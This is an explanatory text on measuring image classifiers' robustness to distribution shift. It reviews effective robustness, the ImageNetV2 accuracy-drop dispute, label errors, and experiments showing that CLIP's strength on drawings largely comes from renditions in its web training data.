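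### The testbed behind the line

Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to 78 standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, trained only on ImageNet-1K and without any technique aimed at robustness. Their testbed of 204 models also includes 86 that use such a technique and 30 with substantially more training data. (The three groups add up to 194, ten short of the stated total.) Fitting the lines to all the models would have hidden some of the improvements they were meant to reveal.

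The line fits standard models closely on some test sets. Its $r^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy it explains, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Few techniques lifted a model much above the line on these test sets. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above it, while a ResNet-101 trained on a private Google collection of 300 million images was 0.23 points below.

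On ImageNet-R the differences were much larger. The highest $\rho$ was 29.1 points, for a model trained on extra data, while the best data augmentation method reached 11.2. Several models with extra data had a $\rho$ near zero or below, so the quantity of data alone doesn't explain the high values. Taori and colleagues tested the effect of quantity directly by training on random fractions of ImageNet, down to 1/32. Accuracy fell, but the models trained on less data stayed on the same line for ImageNetV2. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) uses this result to rule out the size of CLIP's training set as the reason for its high effective robustness.

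A single straight line doesn't fit the ImageNet-A results. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. The slope changes at ResNet-50's accuracy because ResNet-50s were used to select the images. Taori and colleagues therefore fit two separate lines. A single line would give large positive and negative values of $\rho$ that reflect only the change in slope.

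### An unmatched horizontal axis

For test sets with fewer classes, Taori and colleagues put matched clean accuracy on the horizontal axis of their plots. They also redrew the plots with accuracy on all 1,000 classes and concluded that the choice didn't skew their results.

That makes sense if the models keep roughly the same order on both clean tests. Replacing each model's 200-class accuracy with its 1,000-class accuracy shifts the points to the left, and the line fitted to them shifts too, so each model's height above the line hardly changes. An unmatched baseline therefore affects effective robustness less than it affects a plain subtraction.

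Plotting ImageNet-R accuracy against full ImageNet accuracy can mislead when a model's clean accuracy on the full ImageNet is unusually low or high relative to its clean accuracy on the 200 ImageNet-R classes. A model that recognises common objects well but can't tell dog breeds apart would score poorly on the full ImageNet and well on 200 distinct classes. The fitted line would predict low accuracy for it on ImageNet-R, so its ordinary score there would look like robustness.

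The worst error comes from fitting a line to one kind of baseline and applying it to the other. For example, ResNet-50 has a $\rho$ of exactly zero on the rough line through its matched scores. If a tester enters its 76% accuracy on the full ImageNet instead of its matched 92.1%, the expected accuracy on ImageNet-R falls to 13.3%, and ResNet-50 appears to have an effective robustness of +23 points, more than nearly any technique has achieved.

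### Models trained on different data

Effective robustness assumes that the standard test is equally close to every model's training data. This is reasonable if the models were all trained on ImageNet, but CLIP and similar models were trained on captioned images from the web.

Suppose network A was trained on ImageNet and scores 75% on ImageNet photographs and 60% on photographs from a web collection. Network B was trained on the web collection and scores 60% on ImageNet and 75% on the web photographs. Both score 50% on a set of sketches. If ImageNet is the standard test, B looks robust because it scores 50% on the sketches despite scoring only 60% on the standard test. A looks robust for the same reason if the web photographs are the standard test.

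Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found this reversal in practice in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The CLIP models had higher effective robustness when the baseline was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the baseline was a test set made from YFCC images.

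Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two clean accuracies, $x$ and $y$, one for each source of training data:

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

The line becomes a plane. To fit it, they trained models on each source alone and on mixtures of the two. YFCC and LAION, a larger web collection, have captions but no class labels, so the team made labelled test sets by matching captions with ImageNet's class names. For 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, the second baseline changed the fit as follows:

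| Shifted test | $R^2$, ImageNet only | $R^2$, both baselines | Average error, ImageNet only | Average error, both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.33 points | 0.51 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 2.88 | 2.38 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.23 | 1.32 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 7.90 | 2.10 |

Most of the apparent advantage of CLIP models disappeared when both baselines were used. Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION had an effective robustness of 39.8 points on ImageNet-R with the ImageNet baseline alone and 7.5 points with both. On ImageNet-Sketch, it fell from 38.9 to −1.3. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once the comparison accounts for each model's training data.

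This conclusion is right about the adjusted score, but the CLIP model still recognises the drawings. The second baseline made a large difference only on the two rendition sets, and little on the two sets of photographs. A natural explanation is that LAION contains renditions. Its test set would then contain some too, so accuracy on it would partly measure the skill that ImageNet-R tests, and adjusting for that accuracy would remove CLIP's advantage from the score. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports this explanation. CLIP's effective robustness changed strongly with the choice of training images on renditions, but barely changed on DomainNet's photographs.

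Shi and colleagues acknowledge that for web-trained models it is unclear whether these test sets are still outside the training distribution. Their method also requires knowing what each model trained on, which rules out models with private training data. A tester who compares an ImageNet-trained network with a web-trained one can still report $\rho$, but should name the standard test and the models used to fit the line. $\rho$ can't be used to tell whether a gain comes from a better way of learning or from more suitable training images.

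### Sampling error

Sampling error is small compared with drops of this size. With 30,000 images, the 95% margin of error on ResNet-50's 36.1% is 0.5 points. The margin on the clean score is also 0.5 points, because that score comes from fewer images but is closer to 100%. The two scores are independent, so the margin on the drop is the square root of the sum of their squared unrounded margins, which gives a drop of 56.0 ± 0.8 points.

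Small differences between classifiers need more care. The self-attention network beat the plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R by 0.7 points, and treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of 0.8. But both networks saw the same images, and an image that both get right or both get wrong doesn't affect the difference. If $u$ is the share of images that only the first network gets right and $v$ the share that only the second does, the margin is

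$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{u + v - (u - v)^2}{n}}$$

If exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 10% of the images, the margin shrinks to 0.4 points, and a lead of 0.7 points is larger than chance would usually produce. Testers can calculate this margin only if they save the individual predictions. The formula doesn't cover the variation from retraining the same network with a different random seed. It also assumes that the images are independent, but two pictures by the same artist may not be.

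### The dispute over ImageNetV2

A drop in accuracy can be measured precisely and still be explained wrongly. The most careful argument about this concerns ImageNetV2, because the dataset was an attempt to repeat ImageNet's procedure exactly and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* considers three causes for the drop in accuracy. The first is chance, but with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most one point. The second is that a decade of researchers had tuned their models to the original validation images. This should have hurt newer models most, because they had the most opportunity for such tuning. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test came with roughly 1.1 points on the new one. The paper therefore settles on the third cause, a difference between the images, and concludes that the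 new ones were slightly harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of that difficulty to how the team matched the two sets by selection frequency. Estimates of this frequency from about ten workers per image are noisy, and the noise doesn't cancel out.

Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem with coins. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair ones. Somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. These fair coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time on later flips. Similarly, some mediocre photographs from Flickr entered ImageNetV2 as matches for clearer ones because they happened to get generous workers.

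A simplified model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose true selection frequencies follow a particular bell-shaped distribution in the Flickr pool, and one tilted towards higher values in ImageNet. If $n$ workers judge each image, the frequencies $s$ in the matched set have the distribution

$$p_{\text{matched}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+4}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{4}{n+4}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

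With ten workers, 29% of the mixture still looks like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, 9% does.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 new workers. The original study had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNetV2. The new workers' averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the ImageNetV2 images were less clear. Reweighting the images to match the new measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. That figure still contains some bias because measurements from 40 workers are also noisy. One statistical correction for the remaining bias gave 4.6 points, and another gave 3.6 ± 1.5, the figure that later papers usually quote. The last estimate relies on the most assumptions, but all three are well below 11.7. The correction also lowered the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01, which weakens one of the arguments against overfitting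 to the old test.

The classifiers got nearly 12% more of the images wrong. The corrected drop of 3.6 points is an estimate of how much worse they would do on new photographs that are as clear as the old ones. Whether a good classifier should struggle with the less clear ones is a separate question, and the obvious way to approach it is to compare classifiers with people.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of them studied the 1,000 classes, with extra practice on confusing groups such as dogs and monkeys, and then labelled 1,000 images from each set. Their accuracies on the two sets differed by less than one percentage point. On the same images, a ResNet-50 fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

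With 1,000 images per set, the comparison could have missed a human drop of one or two points, but not one of eight. Three of the five people had seen the images at least six months earlier while preparing the labels, but the other two were just as consistent, so memory is an unlikely explanation. A trained person can evidently still classify the less clear photographs in ImageNetV2, which suggests that the models have a real weakness even if Engstrom and colleagues are right about where the images came from.

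### Scoring images with several correct labels

In the human comparison, ResNet-50 scored 84.2% on ImageNet instead of its usual 76%, mainly because Shankar and colleagues used *multi-label accuracy*, which counts an answer as correct if it names anything in the picture. A photograph labelled "desk" may also show a screen and a coffee mug, but either answer would be wrong under top-1 accuracy.

To find the valid labels, three of the researchers reviewed all 182,597 different predictions that 72 models had made on 40,683 images. Top-1 accuracy understated multi-label accuracy by a median of 8.9 points. The models ranked almost the same on both measures, so top-1 accuracy is still usable for comparing them. With multi-label accuracy, the drop on ImageNetV2 shrank to between 5 and 8 points.

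Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, go further, arguing that the drop is largely an artefact of scoring. They tested 315 models with two alternatives to top-1 accuracy. ReaL accuracy counts any label from an expanded list as correct. Their own measure, ASMA, counts how many of a model's top answers are right, using as many answers as the image has labels. It then averages over groups of images with one label, two labels and so on, so that a set with more multi-label images isn't at a disadvantage.

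| Measure | Drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy, original study | 11 to 14 points |
| Top-1 accuracy, corrected by Engstrom and colleagues | 3.6 ± 1.5 on average |
| Multi-label accuracy, models tested by Shankar and colleagues | 5 to 8 |
| Multi-label accuracy, five people | Less than 1 |
| Top-1 accuracy, 315 models tested by Anzaku and colleagues | 6 to 14 |
| ReaL accuracy, the same 315 models | 0 to 11 |
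| ASMA, the same 315 models | 0 to 6 |

The low figures at the bottom may be too low, because the labels for the two sets come from different annotation projects. By those labels, 16% of ImageNet's images and 48% of ImageNetV2's have more than one correct answer. When Shankar and colleagues annotated both sets in the same way, the shares were 30.0% and 34.4%, according to Anzaku and colleagues. If the annotators in the ImageNetV2 project accepted labels more readily, more of the models' answers on that set would count as correct, and the drop would shrink because of the labelling alone.

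The printed formula for ASMA averages over 1,000 yes-or-no decisions per image, nearly all of them an easy "no". A model whose predicted labels were all wrong on composite pictures with nine labels would still score 98%. The paper reports values around 70% on such pictures, so it must have used a different formula. Its conclusion that models do as well or better on ImageNetV2 on average is also stronger than its results support, since a gap remained for most models under both measures.

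Anzaku and colleagues fairly object that the human comparison doesn't make clear which version of ImageNetV2 its images came from. If some came from the two easier versions, part of the fall from 11–14 points to 5–8 would have nothing to do with labels. The corrections in the table also can't simply be added together, because a cluttered photograph is more likely both to have several labels and to make a worker hesitate. Subtracting both effects would count the same images twice.

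### How much label errors can explain

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, sorted the mistakes of 962 models by cause. Two of their categories are really faults of the labels. In a *class overlap* error, the model's answer includes the true class, as when it calls an African elephant a "tusker", which ImageNet defines as any animal with tusks. In a *missing label* error, the model names a second object that is really there. Missing labels alone accounted for up to 60% of top-1 errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The share is highest for accurate models, which have few real mistakes left. (In 2026 Kisel and colleagues relabelled 625 of the classes to deal with such errors.)

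ImageNet-A should have few errors of either kind, because its classes are distinct and its images each show a single object. Peychev and colleagues could explain at most half of the errors on it, even for the best models and counting every category from bad labels to confusions between similar species. The rest were plain failures, which made up a much larger share of the errors than on ImageNet.

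No similar breakdown seems to exist for ImageNet-R, but a simple bound limits how much label errors could matter there. Suppose a share $e$ of the images have a wrong label or a second valid one. Correcting those labels can raise a classifier's accuracy by at most $e$, and only if all its answers on those images had been marked wrong. ResNet-50's drop would then still be at least $56 - 100e$ points, or 51 points if 5% of the images are affected. Correcting the labels of the clean photographs as well could raise the 92.1% baseline, and could lower it only if some answers counted as correct had matched wrong labels. Label errors could explain most of the drop only if more than a quarter of ImageNet-R's labels were still faulty after both crowd workers and graduate students had checked them.

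The same bound gives much less assurance about small differences. Faults in 5% of the images could hide or create a two-point gap between good classifiers, even though the sampling margin is only half a point.

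## Testing web-trained models: were renditions in the training data?

A low score on ImageNet-R shows that a network classifies renditions poorly, whatever it trained on. A high score is harder to interpret because the training data may have included renditions. A network that trained only on photographs must have generalized to a new kind of picture, but for one that trained on millions of cartoons and paintings, ImageNet-R may hardly be a distribution shift.

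The training data for ImageNet-1K networks contains few renditions, because ImageNet's workers had to reject drawings and paintings. But a training set of hundreds of millions of web images may include copies of the test images (*sample contamination*), and it may also include other images in the styles that the test treats as new (*domain contamination*). A web collection can have a lot of domain contamination with hardly any sample contamination.

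### Instagram pretraining

The question of whether renditions were in the training data came up as soon as ImageNet-R was introduced. Hendrycks and colleagues tested two versions of ResNeXt-101, a large relative of ResNet. The version trained only on ImageNet-1K had an error rate of 57.5% on ImageNet-R, compared with 24.2% for a version that had first learned to predict the hashtags of about a billion Instagram images. The paper's text calls this an improvement of 37.5%, but the error rate fell by 33.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 58%.

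More training data didn't always help this much. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images, reduced its error on ImageNet-R only from 63.9% to 62.8%. The rule against drawings and paintings should have kept most renditions out of ImageNet-21K too, but Instagram has no such rule. If 1% of the Instagram images were renditions, the ResNeXt-101 would have seen ten million of them.

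The comparison is confounded because the Instagram set was also about 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K and the two networks were different. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that artistic renditions are common on Instagram, and said that without examining the training images they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for the Instagram-trained network.

### CLIP's results

The same question arises with CLIP on a larger scale. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI's paper introducing CLIP, compared the best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, about 76%. CLIP reached this accuracy without training on ImageNet's labels. Both models were tested on seven natural distribution shifts, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Averaged over the seven, the ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes as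 on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

The scores of smaller CLIP models show large differences between shifts that an average over seven shifts hides. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists results for two models with the same architecture. OpenAI trained one on its private collection of 400 million captioned images. The other is an open copy trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about the same size.

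| Test set | OpenAI's CLIP | CLIP trained on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| ObjectNet | 44.1% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4% | 21.6% |

OpenAI's model is about 13 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but 33 points more accurate on ImageNet-R. (The ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes, so they aren't matched baselines for ImageNet-R.)

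CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained models is much smaller on new photographs than on sketches. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet-trained models predicts 50.2% on ImageNetV2 for a model with CLIP's 63.4% on ImageNet. CLIP scores about six points above that prediction. On ImageNet-Sketch, it scores nearly 30 points above what one would expect of an ImageNet-trained model.

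The two models are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but the LAION model is seven points better on sketches and ten points worse on ImageNet-A. Since the architecture is the same, the training data is the most likely cause of these differences.

The OpenAI team warned against attributing CLIP's robustness to zero-shot classification itself. They noted that a zero-shot model can still rely on patterns its training data shares with the test data, and that CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways.

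### Captions, size or images?

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, tested these differences one at a time. Earlier results had already ruled out the size of the training set, so the remaining candidates were the captions, the text prompts used at test time, the training method and the choice of images.

To isolate the effect of captions, the team needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they looked up the original titles, descriptions and tags. They recovered text for 463,622 training images, and 94% of the time it included the name of the image's class. They then trained two networks on these images, one with CLIP's method and the other with ordinary labels.

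Both kinds of network had roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted images. If captions made CLIP robust, the first network would have been more accurate on shifted images than the second at the same ImageNet accuracy. Giving the first network OpenAI's pretrained text encoder raised its accuracy without raising its effective robustness.

The networks in this experiment were weak. The best caption-trained one scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, which is so close to zero that an advantage is hard to see. A second experiment avoids this problem by removing the captions from YFCC-15M, a collection known to produce robust models. The team pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name, using that name as the class label.

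| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images first, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second network was about as robust as CLIP although it had no language model. The choice of prompts didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Nor did its *contrastive* training method, which teaches a network to give matching items similar representations, because other contrastive networks trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the training images. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers collect varied training images without paying anyone to label them.

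In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a larger group of models. CLIP models trained on any of six web collections were robust, while those trained on the captioned ImageNet images typically lost more than half their accuracy on shifted test sets.

### Different collections, different strengths

If the images are responsible, collections with different images should produce different strengths. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six collections of up to 15 million captioned images each. All six gave the same line on ImageNetV2. On the other tests, no collection was best throughout:

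- Shutterstock, a stock-image website, gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch.
- LAION, Shutterstock and Conceptual Captions, a set of captioned images from web pages, did much better than the rest on ImageNet-R.
- RedCaps, which comes from hand-picked forums on Reddit, gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

This fits the idea that a model does well on the kinds of pictures it has seen. The makers of RedCaps chose forums where people mostly post photographs, and models trained on it do relatively well on a test made of photographs. Shutterstock sells illustrations as well as photographs. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't count the renditions in each collection, so their results can't confirm the explanation.

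Models trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had effective robustness between that of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Training on all 30 million images gave the same line as the 15-million mix, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly between those of the two single-source models. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models had nearly the same effect as mixing their training data equally.

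A model trained on a larger mixture can still be more accurate in absolute terms, but it is less robust than a model with the same ImageNet accuracy trained only on the better collection. If robustness depends on renditions in the training data, this makes sense, because adding a collection with few renditions lowers their share.

### Removing close matches to the test images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched for sample contamination and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Memorising these duplicates could raise a model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by at most 3.1 points, and only if the model would otherwise have misclassified every duplicated sketch.

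However, a training image can be very close to a test image without being a copy. To measure closeness, the team used a CLIP model to convert each image into a list of numbers, or vector, and calculated the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. CLIP classified about 35% of the sketches correctly when their closest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when it was almost a duplicate. This correlation may be partly because conventional drawings are both easier to recognise and more common on the web. The team therefore had to remove the close matches and train again to find out how much they contributed.

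Their rule was to make LAION no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. For a test image $t$, they removed every LAION image $x$ for which

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

where $s$ is the similarity. Suppose the ImageNet image closest to a test sketch of a lighthouse has a similarity of 0.6. A LAION sketch of a lighthouse with a similarity of 0.8 would go. A LAION sketch of a castle with a similarity of 0.5 would stay.

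They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with half the images removed as redundant, and added ImageNet's own training images. Then they trained a new CLIP model on each reduced set:

| Close matches removed | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| To ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
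| To ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| To any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

Close matches clearly help, but CLIP doesn't depend on them. The CLIP model trained without them got 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch, some 30 points more than the roughly 14% expected from an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP must have learned more general features from the size and diversity of its training data.

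They also acknowledged a gap in this argument, which is that removing the sketches most like a test image of a dog leaves sketches of cats, chairs and lighthouses, so CLIP could still learn what sketches look like in general. Another of their experiments suggested that such images mattered. When they removed 50 to 150 million images from LAION-200M, starting with those most similar to ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy on the sketches fell much faster than when they removed the same number at random.

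### Removing every rendition

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by much of the same team, closed the gap by trying to remove all renditions from the training data, whatever they showed. The team first had to decide what counts as a rendition.

They classified an image as *natural* if it kept fine-grained texture, a *rendition* if its texture was flat or simplified, and *ambiguous* if it had elements of both or neither. For example, a blurry photograph with a watermark was natural if it kept its texture, and a drawing on a plain wall was a rendition. A tattoo was ambiguous if much of the surrounding hand or back was visible.

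One annotator sorted 19,000 random LAION images this way, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority vote of the three matched the original label 93% of the time. The team used these labels to train *domain classifiers*, networks that predict an image's style instead of its subject. They set the thresholds strictly enough that 98% of the images a classifier accepted in a validation set were of the right kind, but at those thresholds it missed more than half of the images of that kind.

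These classifiers gave two estimates of how many renditions each collection contains:

| Training set | Renditions, strict threshold | Renditions, default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| LAION-200M | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M without close matches to six test sets | 6.4% | 11.8% |

The last row covers the set from the earlier study, which still contained at least 11 million renditions even by the strict count. The hand labels suggest that the true share in LAION is higher than either estimate, since 4,978 of the 19,000 random images (26%) were renditions.

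The difference in absolute numbers is even larger. By the strict count, ImageNet-1K has about 5,000 renditions and LAION-200M has about 16 million. The few in ImageNet seem to have no effect on how well models classify renditions. When the team trained ResNet-50s on about a million ImageNet images that a classifier had accepted as natural, they did about as well on renditions as ResNet-50s trained on random ImageNet images.

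### Photographs in ImageNet-R

The team also found natural images in ImageNet-R, which is meant to contain only renditions. They labelled 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets by hand, and of the 1,000 from ImageNet-R, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. The domain classifiers, at their default thresholds, put the share of natural images at 9.75%. The hand count of 2.2% is more believable, because about a fifth of the validation images that the classifiers accepted as natural at those thresholds were not natural. Such errors make up a larger share of the accepted images when natural images are rare.

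A few photographs in ImageNet-R raise the overall score only slightly. Suppose a ResNet-50 recognises 92.1% of them, the same as its accuracy on ImageNet's own photographs of these classes. If 2.2% of the images in ImageNet-R are photographs, the model's accuracy on the rest would be 34.8%, compared with the published 36.1% for the full dataset. If 9.75% are photographs, its accuracy on the rest would be about 30%.

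Other sets are less pure. In the same hand count, 10.1% of the DomainNet images labeled as paintings were natural images, and 11.1% of those labeled as photographs were renditions. Comparisons between DomainNet's photographs and paintings will therefore somewhat understate the difference.

The team made cleaned versions of all 12 sets by keeping only the images that the strict classifiers accepted. This removed far more than the misplaced photographs. ImageNet-R shrank from 30,000 images to 15,847, mostly because the classifiers weren't confident enough about the removed images. The cleaned set therefore contains only unmistakable renditions, and scores on it aren't comparable with ordinary ImageNet-R scores.

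### Training on natural images only

The team used the strict classifiers to extract 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition) from LAION-200M. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million images each: LAION-Natural, a random sample of LAION-200M, and two mixtures in which renditions replaced 13 million or 16 million of the natural images.

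| Training set | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets | Natural, cleaned | Rendition, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88% | 21.98% | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million renditions swapped in | 37.28% | 40.48% | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million renditions swapped in | 36.92% | 41.46% | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random LAION images | 37.62% | 40.66% | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Each figure is an average over either five natural test sets or seven rendition test sets. The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on the cleaned rendition sets as the model trained on random images, but almost as accurate on natural images. The ratio between the two models' rendition accuracies stayed about the same for training sets of 4 to 57 million images.

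In the mixtures, adding renditions alone was enough to restore the accuracy. This rules out the explanation that the model was missing ambiguous images, which LAION-Natural also lacks. The last three rows are similar, which makes sense if the hand labels are right, because 26% of 57 million is about 15 million renditions.

The effective robustness of the LAION-Natural models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was much closer to that of ImageNet-trained networks than to that of ordinary CLIP models. So most of the robustness on renditions that the earlier study attributed to the size and diversity of the training data probably came from other renditions in that data.

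On the photographs in ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, models trained on LAION-Natural were as robust as those trained on ordinary LAION images. Drawings in the training data therefore don't explain why CLIP does better than ImageNet-trained networks on unusual photographs. A wider variety of training photographs is a more likely cause.

### How many renditions a model needs

The team also varied the ratio of renditions to natural images. The paper gives two different ranges for the ratio that worked best when accuracy on both kinds of image was weighted equally. The range is 1:3 to 1:1 in the text, but 1:1 to 3:1 in a figure caption. The 13-million mixture, with a ratio of about 1:3.4, did nearly as well on renditions as the 16-million one, so a modest share of renditions is evidently enough for good results.

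In another experiment, they kept the number of natural images fixed and added progressively more renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. Models therefore learn things from photographs that help with drawings, such as the shape of a lighthouse, but adding a rendition improves performance on renditions much more than adding another photograph does.

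### What the experiments leave open

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* calls the robustness of web-trained models an "illusion". That is a fair description of how researchers had interpreted the scores. They had taken CLIP's high accuracy on ImageNet-R as evidence that it could handle kinds of images it had never seen, and the training experiments show that it mostly couldn't.

This doesn't mean the models are defective. Somebody who wants an app to recognise cartoons should train it on cartoons, and the mixtures show that doing so reduces accuracy on photographs by almost nothing. People, too, have usually seen many drawings before a psychologist tests them on one. The result is a problem mainly for someone who expects the same accuracy on a kind of image that is rare on the web.

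The experiments also don't show whether a model must train on renditions of a class to recognise them. It might learn to recognise a sketched dog from photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals. That would be generalisation to a new combination of subject and style, but not to a new style. Removing close matches to the test images lowered accuracy only a little, which hints that models can do this, but any less similar dog sketches stayed in the training data. An experiment could settle the question by removing every sketch of a dog and keeping all the other sketches.

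Several other limits affect how far the results reach:

- The largest training set had 57 million images. OpenAI's CLIP trained on 400 million. The stable ratio from 4 to 57 million suggests that size alone wouldn't close the gap, but this is an extrapolation.
- The team didn't control which subjects appear in each set. LAION-Natural may have few images of things that people mostly draw, such as triceratops, in which case some of the loss would come from missing subjects.
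- The texture rule suits paintings and cartoons better than toys and sculptures. A photograph of a plush elephant shows the fine texture of the fabric, so some images of this kind may have remained in LAION-Natural. If so, the true effect of removing renditions would be larger than the measured one.

### Images that are new to web-trained models

Instead of cleaning the training data, researchers can build a test from images that are unlikely to be on the web. ImageNet-C no longer serves this purpose, because blurry, noisy and heavily compressed photographs are common on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six stranger distortions. "Mosaic" replaces each small tile of a photograph with an unrelated picture of a similar color. "Glitched" shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates the color channels. "Vertical lines" redraws the photograph in short strokes.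 Of the other three, one covers the photograph with geometric shapes, one covers it with small patches of other photographs, and one brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion has five levels of strength. The test uses 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad categories, such as "bird" and "chair", so random guessing is right 6.25% of the time. For networks with 1,000 outputs, the team averaged the probabilities of the fine-grained classes within each category.

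They also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw 600 distorted images for 2.5 seconds apiece and had two more seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table compares the students with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K and the model with the best overall score, a large vision transformer called EVA:

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
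| Mosaic | 28.0% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Brightness checkerboard | 23.4% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Patches of other photographs | 7.0% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| **Average** | **19.9%** | **67.5%** | **47.0%** | **55.2%** |

EVA's overall lead comes from the last three distortions. It was no better than the average student on mosaics and glitched images, and the best student beat it on each of the first three distortions. The 55.2% for the best person is an average of the top student's score on each distortion, since each student saw only two of them.

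The models may also outperform people by using cues that people wouldn't use. At the highest level, the patches cover about 92% of the object, so a model that still answers correctly may be relying on the visible background. Li and colleagues found that models and people tended to fail on different images, which fits this explanation.

GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of what current multimodal language models can do.

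It is harder to establish whether the distortions are new to web-trained models. As evidence, Li and colleagues report a statistical distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. They also argue that LAION-C must be less familiar because models do worse on it. But a test can also be hard because its distortions destroy information, so they checked this by fine-tuning a model on the distortions. Its accuracy on mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%, so enough information was left to recognise most of the objects.

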